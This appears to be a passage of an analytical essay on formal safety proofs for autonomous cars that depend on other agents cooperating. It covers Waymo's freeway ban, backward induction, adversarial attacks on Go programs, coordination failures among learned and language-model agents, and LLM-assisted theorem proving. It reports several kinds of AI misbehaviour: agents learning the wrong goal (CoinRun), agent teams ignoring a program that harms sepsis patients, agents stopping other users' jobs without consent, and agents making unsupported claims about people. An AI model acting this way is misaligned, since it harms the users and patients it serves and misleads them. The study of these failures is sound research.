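Driverless cars do not always follow traffic rules. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), the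 restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems.

People working behind a line of cones rely on drivers to stay out. In Hasuo's terms, Waymo's cars failed to keep their side of the contract. Both kinds of incident involved temporary rules that override the usual ones, so an agent has to know which rule takes priority, as in the Überlingen collision. Cones can close a lane that is marked as open, and a traffic break forbids overtaking that would normally be legal.

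Waymo's overall safety record is nevertheless good. In comparisons published by the company, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Waymo also says that the incidents that led to the freeway ban caused no collisions or injuries.

These facts are compatible because a car can enter a closure many times without hitting anyone, and an injury-crash rate doesn't count those entries. The rate is strong evidence that, on the roads where Waymo drove, its cars were in fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. It is much weaker evidence about any particular assumption in the cars' software. If the software wrongly assumes that another driver will yield, that driver may brake and prevent a crash. A crash can also happen when every assumption about other drivers is correct, for example because a sensor fails.

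The average also depends on where the cars drove. Many miles on city streets are little evidence of how the cars drive through construction zones on freeways. The average may also change as driverless cars meet each other more often, because human drivers may compensate for mistakes that another driverless car would not compensate for.

Rare failures are especially hard to detect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. A car with that rate would have about a 37% chance of completing a million hours without a fatal accident. They want automated cars to be a thousand times safer, and estimate that demonstrating this by driving alone would take about 30 billion miles. Any change to the planning software would require driving those miles again.

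A designer can test an assumption more directly by counting how often it fails, whether or not anyone crashes. The 31.5 m gap assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than 4 m/s², so the designer would record how often it does. Hard braking is much more common than injury crashes, so a useful estimate takes far fewer miles of driving.

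## Whether learned agents have known goals and take winning moves

dGLsc and the equilibrium methods assume that each player's goal is fixed and known, and that a player who can win never misses a winning move. Both assumptions are doubtful for learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training rather than a written control law. A designer can count how often drivers brake harder than 4 m/s², but it is harder to find out what another agent wants, or how often it picks the wrong move despite having the right goal.

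### What A has to know about B

When A goes first at the merge, it relies on working backwards from B's last move. Game theorists call this backward induction and have studied what players must know for it to predict their behaviour.

Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, show that backward induction in a two-move game requires only that A is rational and knows that B will be rational. B doesn't need to know anything about A's reasoning, because it only responds to what A has done. With three moves, the first player must also know that the second knows that the third will be rational. If the lane change has exactly six rounds and each car decides in every round, this chain of knowledge covers twelve decisions. Balkenborg and Winter prove that no weaker condition on rationality and knowledge works for every game with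 the same order of moves. Players also need to know each other's payoffs, and the paper describes the usual assumption that payoffs are common knowledge as "very strong".

Robert Aumann had already proved a similar theorem in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). The theorem assumes that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Critics doubted that players could keep this knowledge after someone made an unexpected move.

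The usual test case is the centipede game, in which Ann and Bob take turns and either can stop the game. With four moves, the version in Aumann (1998), *On the Centipede Game*, has these payoffs:

| Who stops | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob, at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann, at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob, at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| nobody | 6 | 5 |

Bob would stop at move 4, so Ann would stop at move 3, so Bob would stop at move 2. Ann therefore stops at once, and they get 2 and 1 instead of 6 and 5.

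If Ann continues anyway, Bob can no longer believe that rationality is common knowledge, because a rational Ann would have stopped. The argument for what he should do next depended on that belief, so it no longer holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* attributes this objection to Bicchieri and Reny. Binmore likewise holds that rational players need not return to backward induction after such a deviation.

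Aumann replies that analyzing the centipede game doesn't require reasoning about moves that never happen. If everyone knew that everyone chooses rationally when their turn comes, there would be some last move that play could reach. The player who moves just before it would know that the game was about to end, and would do better by stopping first. So the game must end at the first move. But this argument requires the players to know with certainty that everyone chooses rationally, and even a belief with probability 1 is not enough. Testing can't give a designer that certainty about a learned agent.

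According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two sides disagree mainly about how players revise their beliefs after an unexpected move. Backward induction works if the players treat every position as the start of a new game and expect rational play from then on. dGLsc builds in this assumption, because its winning regions depend only on the current state. Even if car B has just made two inexplicable moves, dGLsc still assumes that the car's next move will be the right one. According to the encyclopedia, this attitude is acceptable after one deviation but less convincing when deviations are frequent or systematic.

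Doubt about later moves can also prevent cooperation between rational players. In an example by Halpern, Ann and Bob would each get 3 if they both kept going, but Ann stops at once because she knows Bob would stop at his turn. He would stop because, if she went on, he would be unsure whether she would choose sensibly later. Both players are rational at every move, and both know it. In dGLsc, a good run like the one where both keep going would be enough for both players to win.

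Aumann's theorem and related theorems also assume that no player gets the same payoff from two different outcomes. A yes-or-no goal breaks this condition in any game with three or more outcomes. Megiddo (2023) points out in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information* that rationality does not determine what a player does when two options are equally good. Adding a tiny preference to break the tie does not solve this, because the choice may matter a great deal to another player. Megiddo calls a choice friendly if, among the options that are best for oneself, it is the best for the other player. dGLsc assumes friendly choices whenever both players can win, and this assumption needs separate evidence even for a perfectly rational agent.

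### Reading a goal from behaviour

If B's manufacturer doesn't publish B's goal, A's designer could try to infer it from how B drives, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formulated the problem in 2000, noted that it never has a unique solution, because a reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour optimal. The equivalent in dGLsc is the goal "true", which any run achieves.

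More data does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose B has yielded in a thousand recorded merges, and the road markings gave the other car priority each time. B's goal may be to avoid a crash or to obey the markings. Both goals fit all thousand merges, but they would lead B to act differently when A goes first where the markings give B priority.

The manufacturer may not know the goal either. It knows what it rewarded during training, but an agent can learn a different goal that earned the same reward. In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a computer game in which the agent earns a reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the end. They still avoided obstacles skilfully, so a test of skill alone would not have revealed the problem.

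Butte and Platzer's monotonicity theorem helps a designer who has several candidate goals for B. It implies that if A can win when B's goal is `Q₁ ∧ Q₂`, A can also win when B's goal is only `Q₁` or only `Q₂`. The designer can therefore join all the candidates with "and" and prove the claim once. At the merge, the candidates "true", "no crash" and "b=0" combine to "b=0", and A can go first. If the list also includes "no crash and b=1", no outcome satisfies every candidate. B's combined goal is then "false", so A and B cannot cooperate, and the formula has the same meaning as in dGL. A designer who knows nothing about B's goal must therefore assume the worst case.

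This method is limited in longer games. The theorem shows that A has a winning strategy for each candidate goal, but the strategies may differ, and A would have to know B's goal to pick the right one.

### Models of mistakes

Even an agent with a known goal may choose badly. Reinhard Selten introduced the trembling hand, the best-known way to include mistakes in a game. Every player picks each wrong option with some small probability, and an equilibrium must survive as these probabilities shrink to zero. This rules out B's empty threat to go whatever A does, because A might go by mistake and B would then have to carry out the threat. But Selten used mistakes to choose between equilibria, and they disappear in the limit, so the theory does not predict how often two cars will crash.

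That requires the probability to stay above zero. A rational A may then accept a known risk of a crash, as in the example of B's unreliable brakes. If B fails to yield once in 10,000 meetings, and A still gets 2 for going first and 1 for yielding, A would yield only if the payoff for a crash were below about −10,000.

In quantal response models, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in the 1990s, players make a mistake less often when it loses them more payoff. In the most common version, the probability that a player picks an option is proportional to e^(λu), where u is the option's payoff and λ measures how reliably the player picks the best option. At λ = 0, all options are equally likely. After A has gone, B gets 1 for yielding and 0 for crashing, so it crashes with probability 1/(1 + e^λ). This is one in 10,000 when λ is about 9.2. With the same λ and a crash payoff of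 −1, the probability would be about one in 100 million.

The formula also makes goals harder to infer, because only the product of λ and the payoff difference affects behaviour. A careful driver who mildly dislikes crashes behaves the same as a careless driver who strongly dislikes them.

### One missed move in 10,000 meetings

Suppose a proof that A can go first relies on B to brake, and B misses this move once in 10,000 meetings. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one in 10,000 meetings is:

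`1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%`

| Number of meetings | B misses 1 in 10,000 | B misses 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | practically certain | 63% |

A zero-sum guarantee doesn't depend on B's goals or on whether B takes winning moves, because it covers every move B could make within the model's physical limits. Where A can win only with B's help, one mistake by B may make A lose. Neither dGL nor dGLsc protects A from its own mistakes.

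How much A loses when B misses a move depends on the game. In the lane change, B has to widen the gap in six rounds. If B misses each move with probability 1/10,000, about 6 in 10,000 lane changes fail, but A stays safely in its lane when that happens. At the merge, a single missed move causes a crash. A designer can tolerate far more mistakes if A relies on B only for progress and can always stay safe by itself.

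To show with 95% confidence that B misses fewer than one move in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 meetings without a miss. As with Waymo's crash rate, the average also doesn't show where the failures occur. If B's misses all happen at one junction when the sun is low, a commuter who meets such cars there every evening faces a much higher risk than the average.

### Superhuman players that miss winning moves

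Go is a good test of whether strong learned agents take their winning moves, because the players move in turn, see the whole board and have known, exactly opposite goals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, which the adversary could query but not inspect. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

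The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo used ten million search steps per move. Yet it loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo doesn't protect before the adversary can capture it. Human experts learned to win the same way.

Both models of mistakes fit this result poorly. KataGo's mistakes are not independent slips, because the adversary can cause them in nearly every game. They are also not rare, even though each one loses the game. A quantal response model could account for them only by replacing the true payoffs with KataGo's wrong estimate of the position, and a designer would have to know about that error beforehand.

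In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was the ring positions that KataGo's developer had already added to its training. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which the program and an adversary took turns to improve. For the third, they built a new program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. They then trained new adversaries against each program.

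| Defence | New adversary wins | Search steps per move by the program |
|---|---|---|
| training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| nine rounds of attack and defence, another adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

KataGo is already superhuman at 64 steps. Four of the five adversaries used variations of the ring. The adversary in the first row found a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Training this adversary took only 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

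The defences did help. After the nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of its games against the attacks it had trained on, and the adversary that won 81% at 512 steps won 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little compute, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program robust. But the programs did not learn the general lesson that a human beginner takes from one example.

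Other drivers do not spend months training to defeat car B, so these win rates are weak evidence of how often B would fail in ordinary traffic. The vision transformer's losses to the original adversary are more relevant, because that adversary had never trained against it. At 512 steps, the transformer lost 250 of 10,000 games (2.5%) to this adversary, which amateurs can beat. A new model of car with an unusual driving style could likewise bring B into situations where it fails, without anyone intending it.

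These Go results are two to four years old, but experiments from 2026 found similar weaknesses in other games. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-game agents that were closely matched in direct play ended up 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, although each defence was tested in only one run. A good record against ordinary opponents therefore doesn't reliably predict how an agent will perform against an unusual one.

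*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies agents that learned by playing against themselves, in seven environments. An adversary could remove some of their actions. In a family of small poker games, choosing which actions to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Further training did not help the agents recover. This attack changes the rules of the game, while safety proofs are based on fixed rules. For example, if ice prevents car B from braking hard, a guarantee for car A that relies on B doing so fails, but a zero-sum guarantee still holds as long as A's own brakes work as modelled.

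The closest evidence for driving is Hu's adversarial simulation, in which the car's inference failed about 240 times per 10,000 trials. A failure rate of one in 10,000 may be realistic for ordinary traffic, but it would be optimistic against an opponent that has learned the car's weaknesses.

### Withdrawing trust in time

Defenders of less pessimistic methods reply that A doesn't have to trust B blindly. In 2018, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a robot planner that predicts people's movements with the quantal response formula, but treats λ as unknown and updates its estimate after each observed movement. While a person moves as predicted, the robot can pass close by. If the person does something unexpected, low values of λ become more likely, the predictions spread out over more possible movements, and the robot keeps its distance. Hu's inference-based safety filter builds on a similar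 idea.

To see how much this can help in the merge, suppose 99% of drivers are attentive. In each half-second after A decides to go, a driver who has not yet braked does so with probability 90% if attentive and 5% if inattentive. B can still stop if it brakes within a second. If A always relies on B to brake, A goes first in about 98% of meetings and crashes in the other 2%.

Now suppose A checks after half a second whether B has braked. If B hasn't, the probability that B is inattentive rises from 1% to 9%, and the probability that B won't brake in time rises from 2% to 17%. A can still stop before the merge, even if it needs another half-second to apply its brakes, so it gives way. With this check, A avoids all of those crashes and still goes first in 89% of meetings, whereas a car that always assumed the worst would never go first.

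The result depends on how early attentive drivers brake. If they usually braked in the last tenth of a second, A would have to give way nearly every time, because it could not tell them apart from inattentive drivers while it could still stop. A also assumes that B will keep braking once it starts, so the check would fail against an opponent that brakes briefly and then accelerates.

A designer can limit this risk by letting A rely on B only while A is still in its zero-sum winning region for "no crash". In the merge, A leaves that region 10 m before the merge point. If B makes a mistake before then, A loses only its chance to go first. After that, A can learn that B is unreliable only when it is too late to respond.

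## Whether learned agents coordinate and help

Even if B has a known goal and never misses a winning move, A may be unable to rely on B. If several joint solutions would satisfy both cars, they have to settle on the same one. If B reaches its goal whatever it does, A needs B to pick the option that helps A. dGLsc assumes both this coordination and this help. Butte and Platzer leave for future work the case where players would first have to agree to cooperate.

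Both problems arise when an agent is indifferent between options. Training pushes an agent towards higher reward, so when two options earn the same reward, its choice depends on something else, such as the random numbers at the start of training, the partners it trained with, or a habit it picked up from text. Two manufacturers could train car B for the same goal and produce one car that yields to A when yielding doesn't lower its own reward and another that doesn't yield. A's designer could not use the formula for B's goal to tell the two cars apart.

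### Partners from separate training runs

Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, or playing with copies of themselves. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show why agents trained this way can fail with a partner they haven't trained with. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive its payoff. Otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9.

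An agent and its copy settle on one of the nine levers and earn 1 point every time. A second pair, trained separately, does the same but may settle on a different lever. When an agent from the first pair plays with one from the second, they match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would do much better if both chose the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, but self-play never leads to it. In dGLsc, both players would win this game because a good run exists.

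Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, changes the partner an agent trains with. Let J be the team's score, π₁ and π₂ the two players' strategies, and φ a relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all such relabellings. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers, so an agent can no longer learn which of them its partner prefers, and training leads it to the 0.9 lever. Hu and colleagues give the example of firms whose autonomous cars meet in new situations every day. The firms would only have to agree on how to train their cars, not on what the cars do in each situation.

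Other-Play cannot create a convention, though. When two cars meet head-on, left and right are mirror images, so if each car guesses a side, they pass safely half the time. If a safe pass is worth 1, a crash 0, and stopping 0.6 whatever the other car does, cars trained with Other-Play would both learn to stop.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether firms would also need to share their code. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, a cooperative card game, and trained eight pairs of agents with each. They kept the 11 versions whose agents played well with their own training partners. Agents from different versions scored an average of 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from separate runs of the same version. Differences in the code therefore made no noticeable difference to scores, at least in this game and among versions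 whose agents already played well with their training partners.

### Training for unfamiliar partners

Recent language models do far better than these methods. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models two hours to write a program that plays a cooperative game well with a partner program from an independent run. The models could run and revise their programs, but could test them only with copies of the same program and other partners they wrote. Each run started from scratch with a differently worded prompt.

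The table compares their programs with older methods in three kitchens of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. In each cell, the first number is the average score with the agent's own training partner and the second is the score with a partner from a separate run.

| Method | Demo Cook Simple | Grounded Coordination Simple | Test-Time Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| self-play | 172 / 36 | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 |
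| Other-Play | 149 / 47 | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 |
| program by GPT-6 Astra | 198 / 191 | 138 / 137 | 161 / 155 |
| program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 / 196 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 |

Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together, and the pairing of Astra and Fable did best. Familiarity with the game probably doesn't explain all of this, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens, and the programs also did well in two kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed.

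Chirra and colleagues then repeated the experiment with one change, telling the models to maximise the score with their own copies instead. The game and its reward stayed the same. The more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with their copies, but the gap between that score and their score with strangers was also larger. A more capable car B may therefore be a better or a worse partner for A, depending on which partners its manufacturer designed it to work with.

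Both players in these games get the same score, so one can never win while the other loses. The games test whether agents can find a joint solution, but not whether an agent that has already won will help another that hasn't.

Models that act without this process of testing and revision do much worse. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. They share 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light as a signal without penalty, but they have not agreed what the light means. She can also remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which carries a 5-point penalty and guarantees them a total of 5. Signalling to a stranger who is equally likely to read the light either way scores 0 on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

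Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro decided that a lit lamp usually means "cat", while GPT-5.2 thought "dog" was the natural meaning. Some models changed their choices when Hayler and colleagues described the signals as red and blue lights or translated the game into German, although the payoffs stayed the same. Learning that the partner was the same model didn't help either. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%.

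Most of these models are about a year old, but newer models are not always better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving both players a short written statement of general coordination principles solved the problem in this game, because the models then took the safe 5 points. Yielding at the merge is similar to taking those points.

### Copies that make the same choice

Two cars from one manufacturer may run identical software. This makes coordination easier when both cars have to do the same thing, but at the merge one has to go and the other has to yield.

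Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had copies of 13 language models play single-round games without communicating. Each copy knew that the others were the same model. On their scale, 0 is the result of the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 is the best possible joint result and −1 the worst. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.86 to 1 in four. Several smaller models did well when the players had to make the same choice but scored below −0.5 when they had to make different ones. Copies with the same information and reasoning tend to choose the same action, which at a merge means that both cars go or both stop.

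*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes this effect in larger groups. Nine agents choose between two services or wait. One service can complete six jobs and the other two, so the group can complete eight. Agents choosing independently with the best possible probabilities would complete 7.4 on average. In the experiment, agents received random numbers they could use to decide. Groups completed more jobs when each agent had a different number than when all nine had the same one, even though, in two of the models, agents chose each service about as often in both cases.

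A shared coin toss at the merge works only because it gives the cars different roles. If heads meant "go" for both cars, they would crash whenever the coin landed heads.

### Repeated games

Agents that meet repeatedly can learn each other's habits. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a large set of two-player games. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They did worse in games that require coordination.

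One of these was Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. The obvious solution is to take turns, as two cars could if they met at the same merge every day, but GPT-4 failed to match this pattern. Among the later models tested in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the last round of the same game, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

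In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The models had similar average coordination rates, from 0.62 to 0.85. These averages are hard to interpret because they include matching pennies, where one player wants the choices to differ.

Cooperation varied much more. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. The models also differed in the tenth and last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in it, although it had cooperated more than half the time in every earlier round.

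A player loses points by cooperating in the last round, so dGLsc would not assume that it cooperates. But every model faced the same payoffs, so the differences in how often they cooperated must come from the models themselves. Cooperation rates can also change with an update. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, while its successors GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano cooperated 6.3% and 1.5% of the time. If A's proof assumes that B will cooperate against its own interest, A's designer would have to test B again after every software update.

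The exact percentages may be unreliable because nine of the newest models played only against fixed strategies, once per combination, and the trial counts that Affonso gives for the study's two parts add up to more than the stated total.

### Problems outside an agent's assigned task

Language-model agents that work as a team towards the same goal may also each leave it to another to prevent an accident. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model.

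In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both requirements and had to decide which mattered more.

Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, and with Claude Opus 4.7, 36 points fewer. The gap was only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Testing one agent alone, or a team on one task, is therefore a poor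 guide to how a team will behave on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did. When they noticed it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore the problem or leave it to someone else, even though any programmer could have edited the shared files. Across the five models, single agents caught about 24 points more cases than teams. The difference fell to 4 points when the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

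The evidence has two weaknesses. Another language model, which had access to each run's outcome, labelled the agents' behaviour. Those outcomes could have influenced its labels, though it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Developers often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, because an agent that changes other people's work without permission can also cause harm. For an agent that stays within its task, fixing someone else's mistake may have a downside. A goal formula such as "no patient comes to harm" does not include the resulting reluctance to help.

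Srinivasan and colleagues tried many remedies, and found that having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap in the sepsis task. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It brought teams back to about the level of a single agent in the sepsis task, but closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task.

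### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those teams had the same goals. Cars at a merge are more like the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), where each agent served a different user and shared a limited resource with the others. *Worse Together* compared these teams with a single coordinator that served all the users. The table shows how close Claude Opus 5 came to the best possible result in three of the paper's four environments.

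| Shared resource | Coordinator | Team that can communicate | Team with a remedy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| computing budget | 64% | 30% | better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users | a lead who ranks jobs by value |
| time to add code before a release | 92% | 81% | 97% | a lead, a known order of priority and a cut-off |
| clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 95% | stricter booking instructions |

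With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. By contrast, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually had a higher total score, so an agent can improve the group's result while harming the user whose job it stops.

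The fourth environment comes closest to dGLsc's assumption about free help. A group of personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user made a special request. Some requests did not make the other users worse off, such as a request to pay more than an even share so that the others could pay less. The coordinator still fulfilled these requests about twice as often as the teams did. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request.

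Much of this was a failure to read messages in time. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in view at that point in only 47% to 67% of runs. Even when the request was in view, the group failed to honour it about a third to nearly half of the time. An assumption that B will help when it can therefore depends on B noticing what A needs as well as being willing to help.

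### Self-play on the road

Some developers train driving software entirely by self-play. The best-known example is GIGAFLOW, which Apple researchers published in 2025. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), it drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a vehicle collided or left the road. *SHRED* (2026) describes how GIGAFLOW trains one policy for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and varies their behaviour mainly through extra inputs to that policy.

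The 3 million kilometres come from traffic in which every road user ran the same policy. The figure is therefore comparable to the first number in each cell of the Overcooked table, which poorly predicted how well self-play agents did with strangers. The varied behaviour during training should make GIGAFLOW more robust than a policy that only met identical partners, but all its road users still learned together. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW also trained only on synthetic maps, with the same dynamics for every agent.

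GIGAFLOW also outperformed earlier methods when tested among recorded human drivers, although it had never trained on human driving. This is good evidence that it can cope with the way people drive, but weaker evidence about who gives way, because recorded drivers cannot react to the car. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. To address this, it rewards the policy during self-play for behaving like a separate model of human driving.

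Hayler and colleagues mention Waymo's driverless cars as an example of problems with breaking ties. In December 2025, two of them touched at low speed while turning on a dead-end street in San Francisco and blocked the road. Later that month, a power cut put out many of the city's traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo said that its cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm what to do at a dark signal, and that a sudden increase in these requests caused delays. Asking was a reasonable precaution for each car, but many cars with the same software asked at once.

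Two incidents are too few to show how often such problems occur, and Waymo's injury-crash statistics don't include standoffs. Both incidents involved cars from the same company, which can fix a problem by updating its whole fleet. If cars from two companies blocked each other, the companies would first have to agree on which car should behave differently.

### Conventions, messages and promises

Defenders of dGLsc's optimistic assumptions could reply that agents usually coordinate well once they have a convention, a leader or a way to communicate. The experiments partly support this, but what helps depends on the situation.

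A written convention can help A a great deal, but only if B follows the same one. Chirra and colleagues tested this with Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards and give each other hints about them. One test partner was a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. Programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 7.4 points with this bot, and 18.5 when the model had received a description of the conventions. The bot scores 21.1 with copies of itself. With bots trained on records of human games, the same description made little difference, and programs by two of the four models scored slightly lower when the models had received it.

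Having a leader helped with the computing budget and in the sepsis task, but not with the personal assistants. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with Opus 5 and let only a leader place the order, the group honoured the request in 47% of runs, against 46% with no change. Blocking the order until the agent had read all its messages raised this to 73%.

Communication alone can make agents perform worse. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without messaging and 70% with it. The teams without messaging could still pass on information through shared patient notes and a calendar. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that communication consistently helped in the Prisoner's Dilemma but tended to reduce coordination in Battle of the Sexes, although the second game had few runs.

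At the merge, one message would be enough. B promises to yield and then yields whether or not A answers. A goes only if it receives and understands the promise while it can still stop, and otherwise yields too. If one message in 100 is lost or arrives too late, both cars stop in one meeting in 100, but they don't crash. The cars also need a rule for who makes the promise, such as lane priority, because if both promised, both would have to stop.

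With this protocol, B no longer has to guess what A wants, but A has to rely on B to do what it promises. Messages from learned agents are not always reliable. In more than half of the personal-assistant runs with Claude teams, at least one agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support. A false promise at the merge could cause a crash, so A would need some assurance that B's controller cannot go after promising to yield.

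## Whether a proof can be tied to the agent that acts

A proof about a game shows that a winning strategy exists, but a controller that learned to drive by trial and error may follow a different strategy. For example, even if a theorem shows that car B can yield as promised, B's software may not yield.

For hand-programmed controllers, a direct remedy is the constructive version of dGL that Symbolaris describes, in which each proof corresponds to a program that plays the winning strategy. A learned controller doesn't come from a proof, so engineers have to compare its choices with one, either before deployment or while it drives.

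### What the provers can do

dGL has KeYmaera X, but the nonzero-sum logics don't seem to have a theorem prover yet. Butte leaves an implementation of dGL3 and case studies to future work, and the paper on dGLsc doesn't describe an implementation either.

Until someone builds one, a designer can translate the formulas into dGL and prove them in KeYmaera X.

Hard proofs in KeYmaera X used to require an expert. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* connects the prover to GPT-5. The model first analyses the game, including which player controls which actions, and then writes a proof script. KeYmaera X runs the script and reports where it fails, and the model summarises the lessons from that attempt before trying again. Because KeYmaera X checks every step, a mistake by the model can waste a run but shouldn't produce a false theorem.

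The researchers tried this on five problems: predator and prey populations, a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction, the coolant system of a nuclear power plant, and an oscillator. KeYmaera X's own automation proved none of them. With GPT-5, KeYmaera X proved all five, but it proved only two when GPT-5 received the full history of its attempts instead of a summary.

Each problem got two sets of four parallel runs, with a budget of $12 per set. Nine of the ten sets produced a proof, taking 17 to 47 minutes and $2 to $7 in model calls. A human expert had needed three days for the coolant proof.

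In the predator-prey problem, a forest department has to keep both populations above a minimum. It can add animals from time to time, but an opponent decides how long it must wait between additions. In the model's proof, the department tops up both populations to their equilibrium, where they stay however long the wait is.

The researchers also tested whether the system could find control strategies. It received a game and an informal description of the strategy they wanted, and had to work out which choices were safe and from which starting conditions. It solved four of the five problems within a $10 budget. It apparently failed on the coolant system, the only problem that used up the budget. An earlier synthesis tool solved none.

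Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, so these results probably understate what is possible now. But all five problems involve one controller in an uncertain environment, and none includes a second agent with its own goal. Faster proving also doesn't help a designer check whether the formula describes B's goal correctly.

### Which choices an envelope permits

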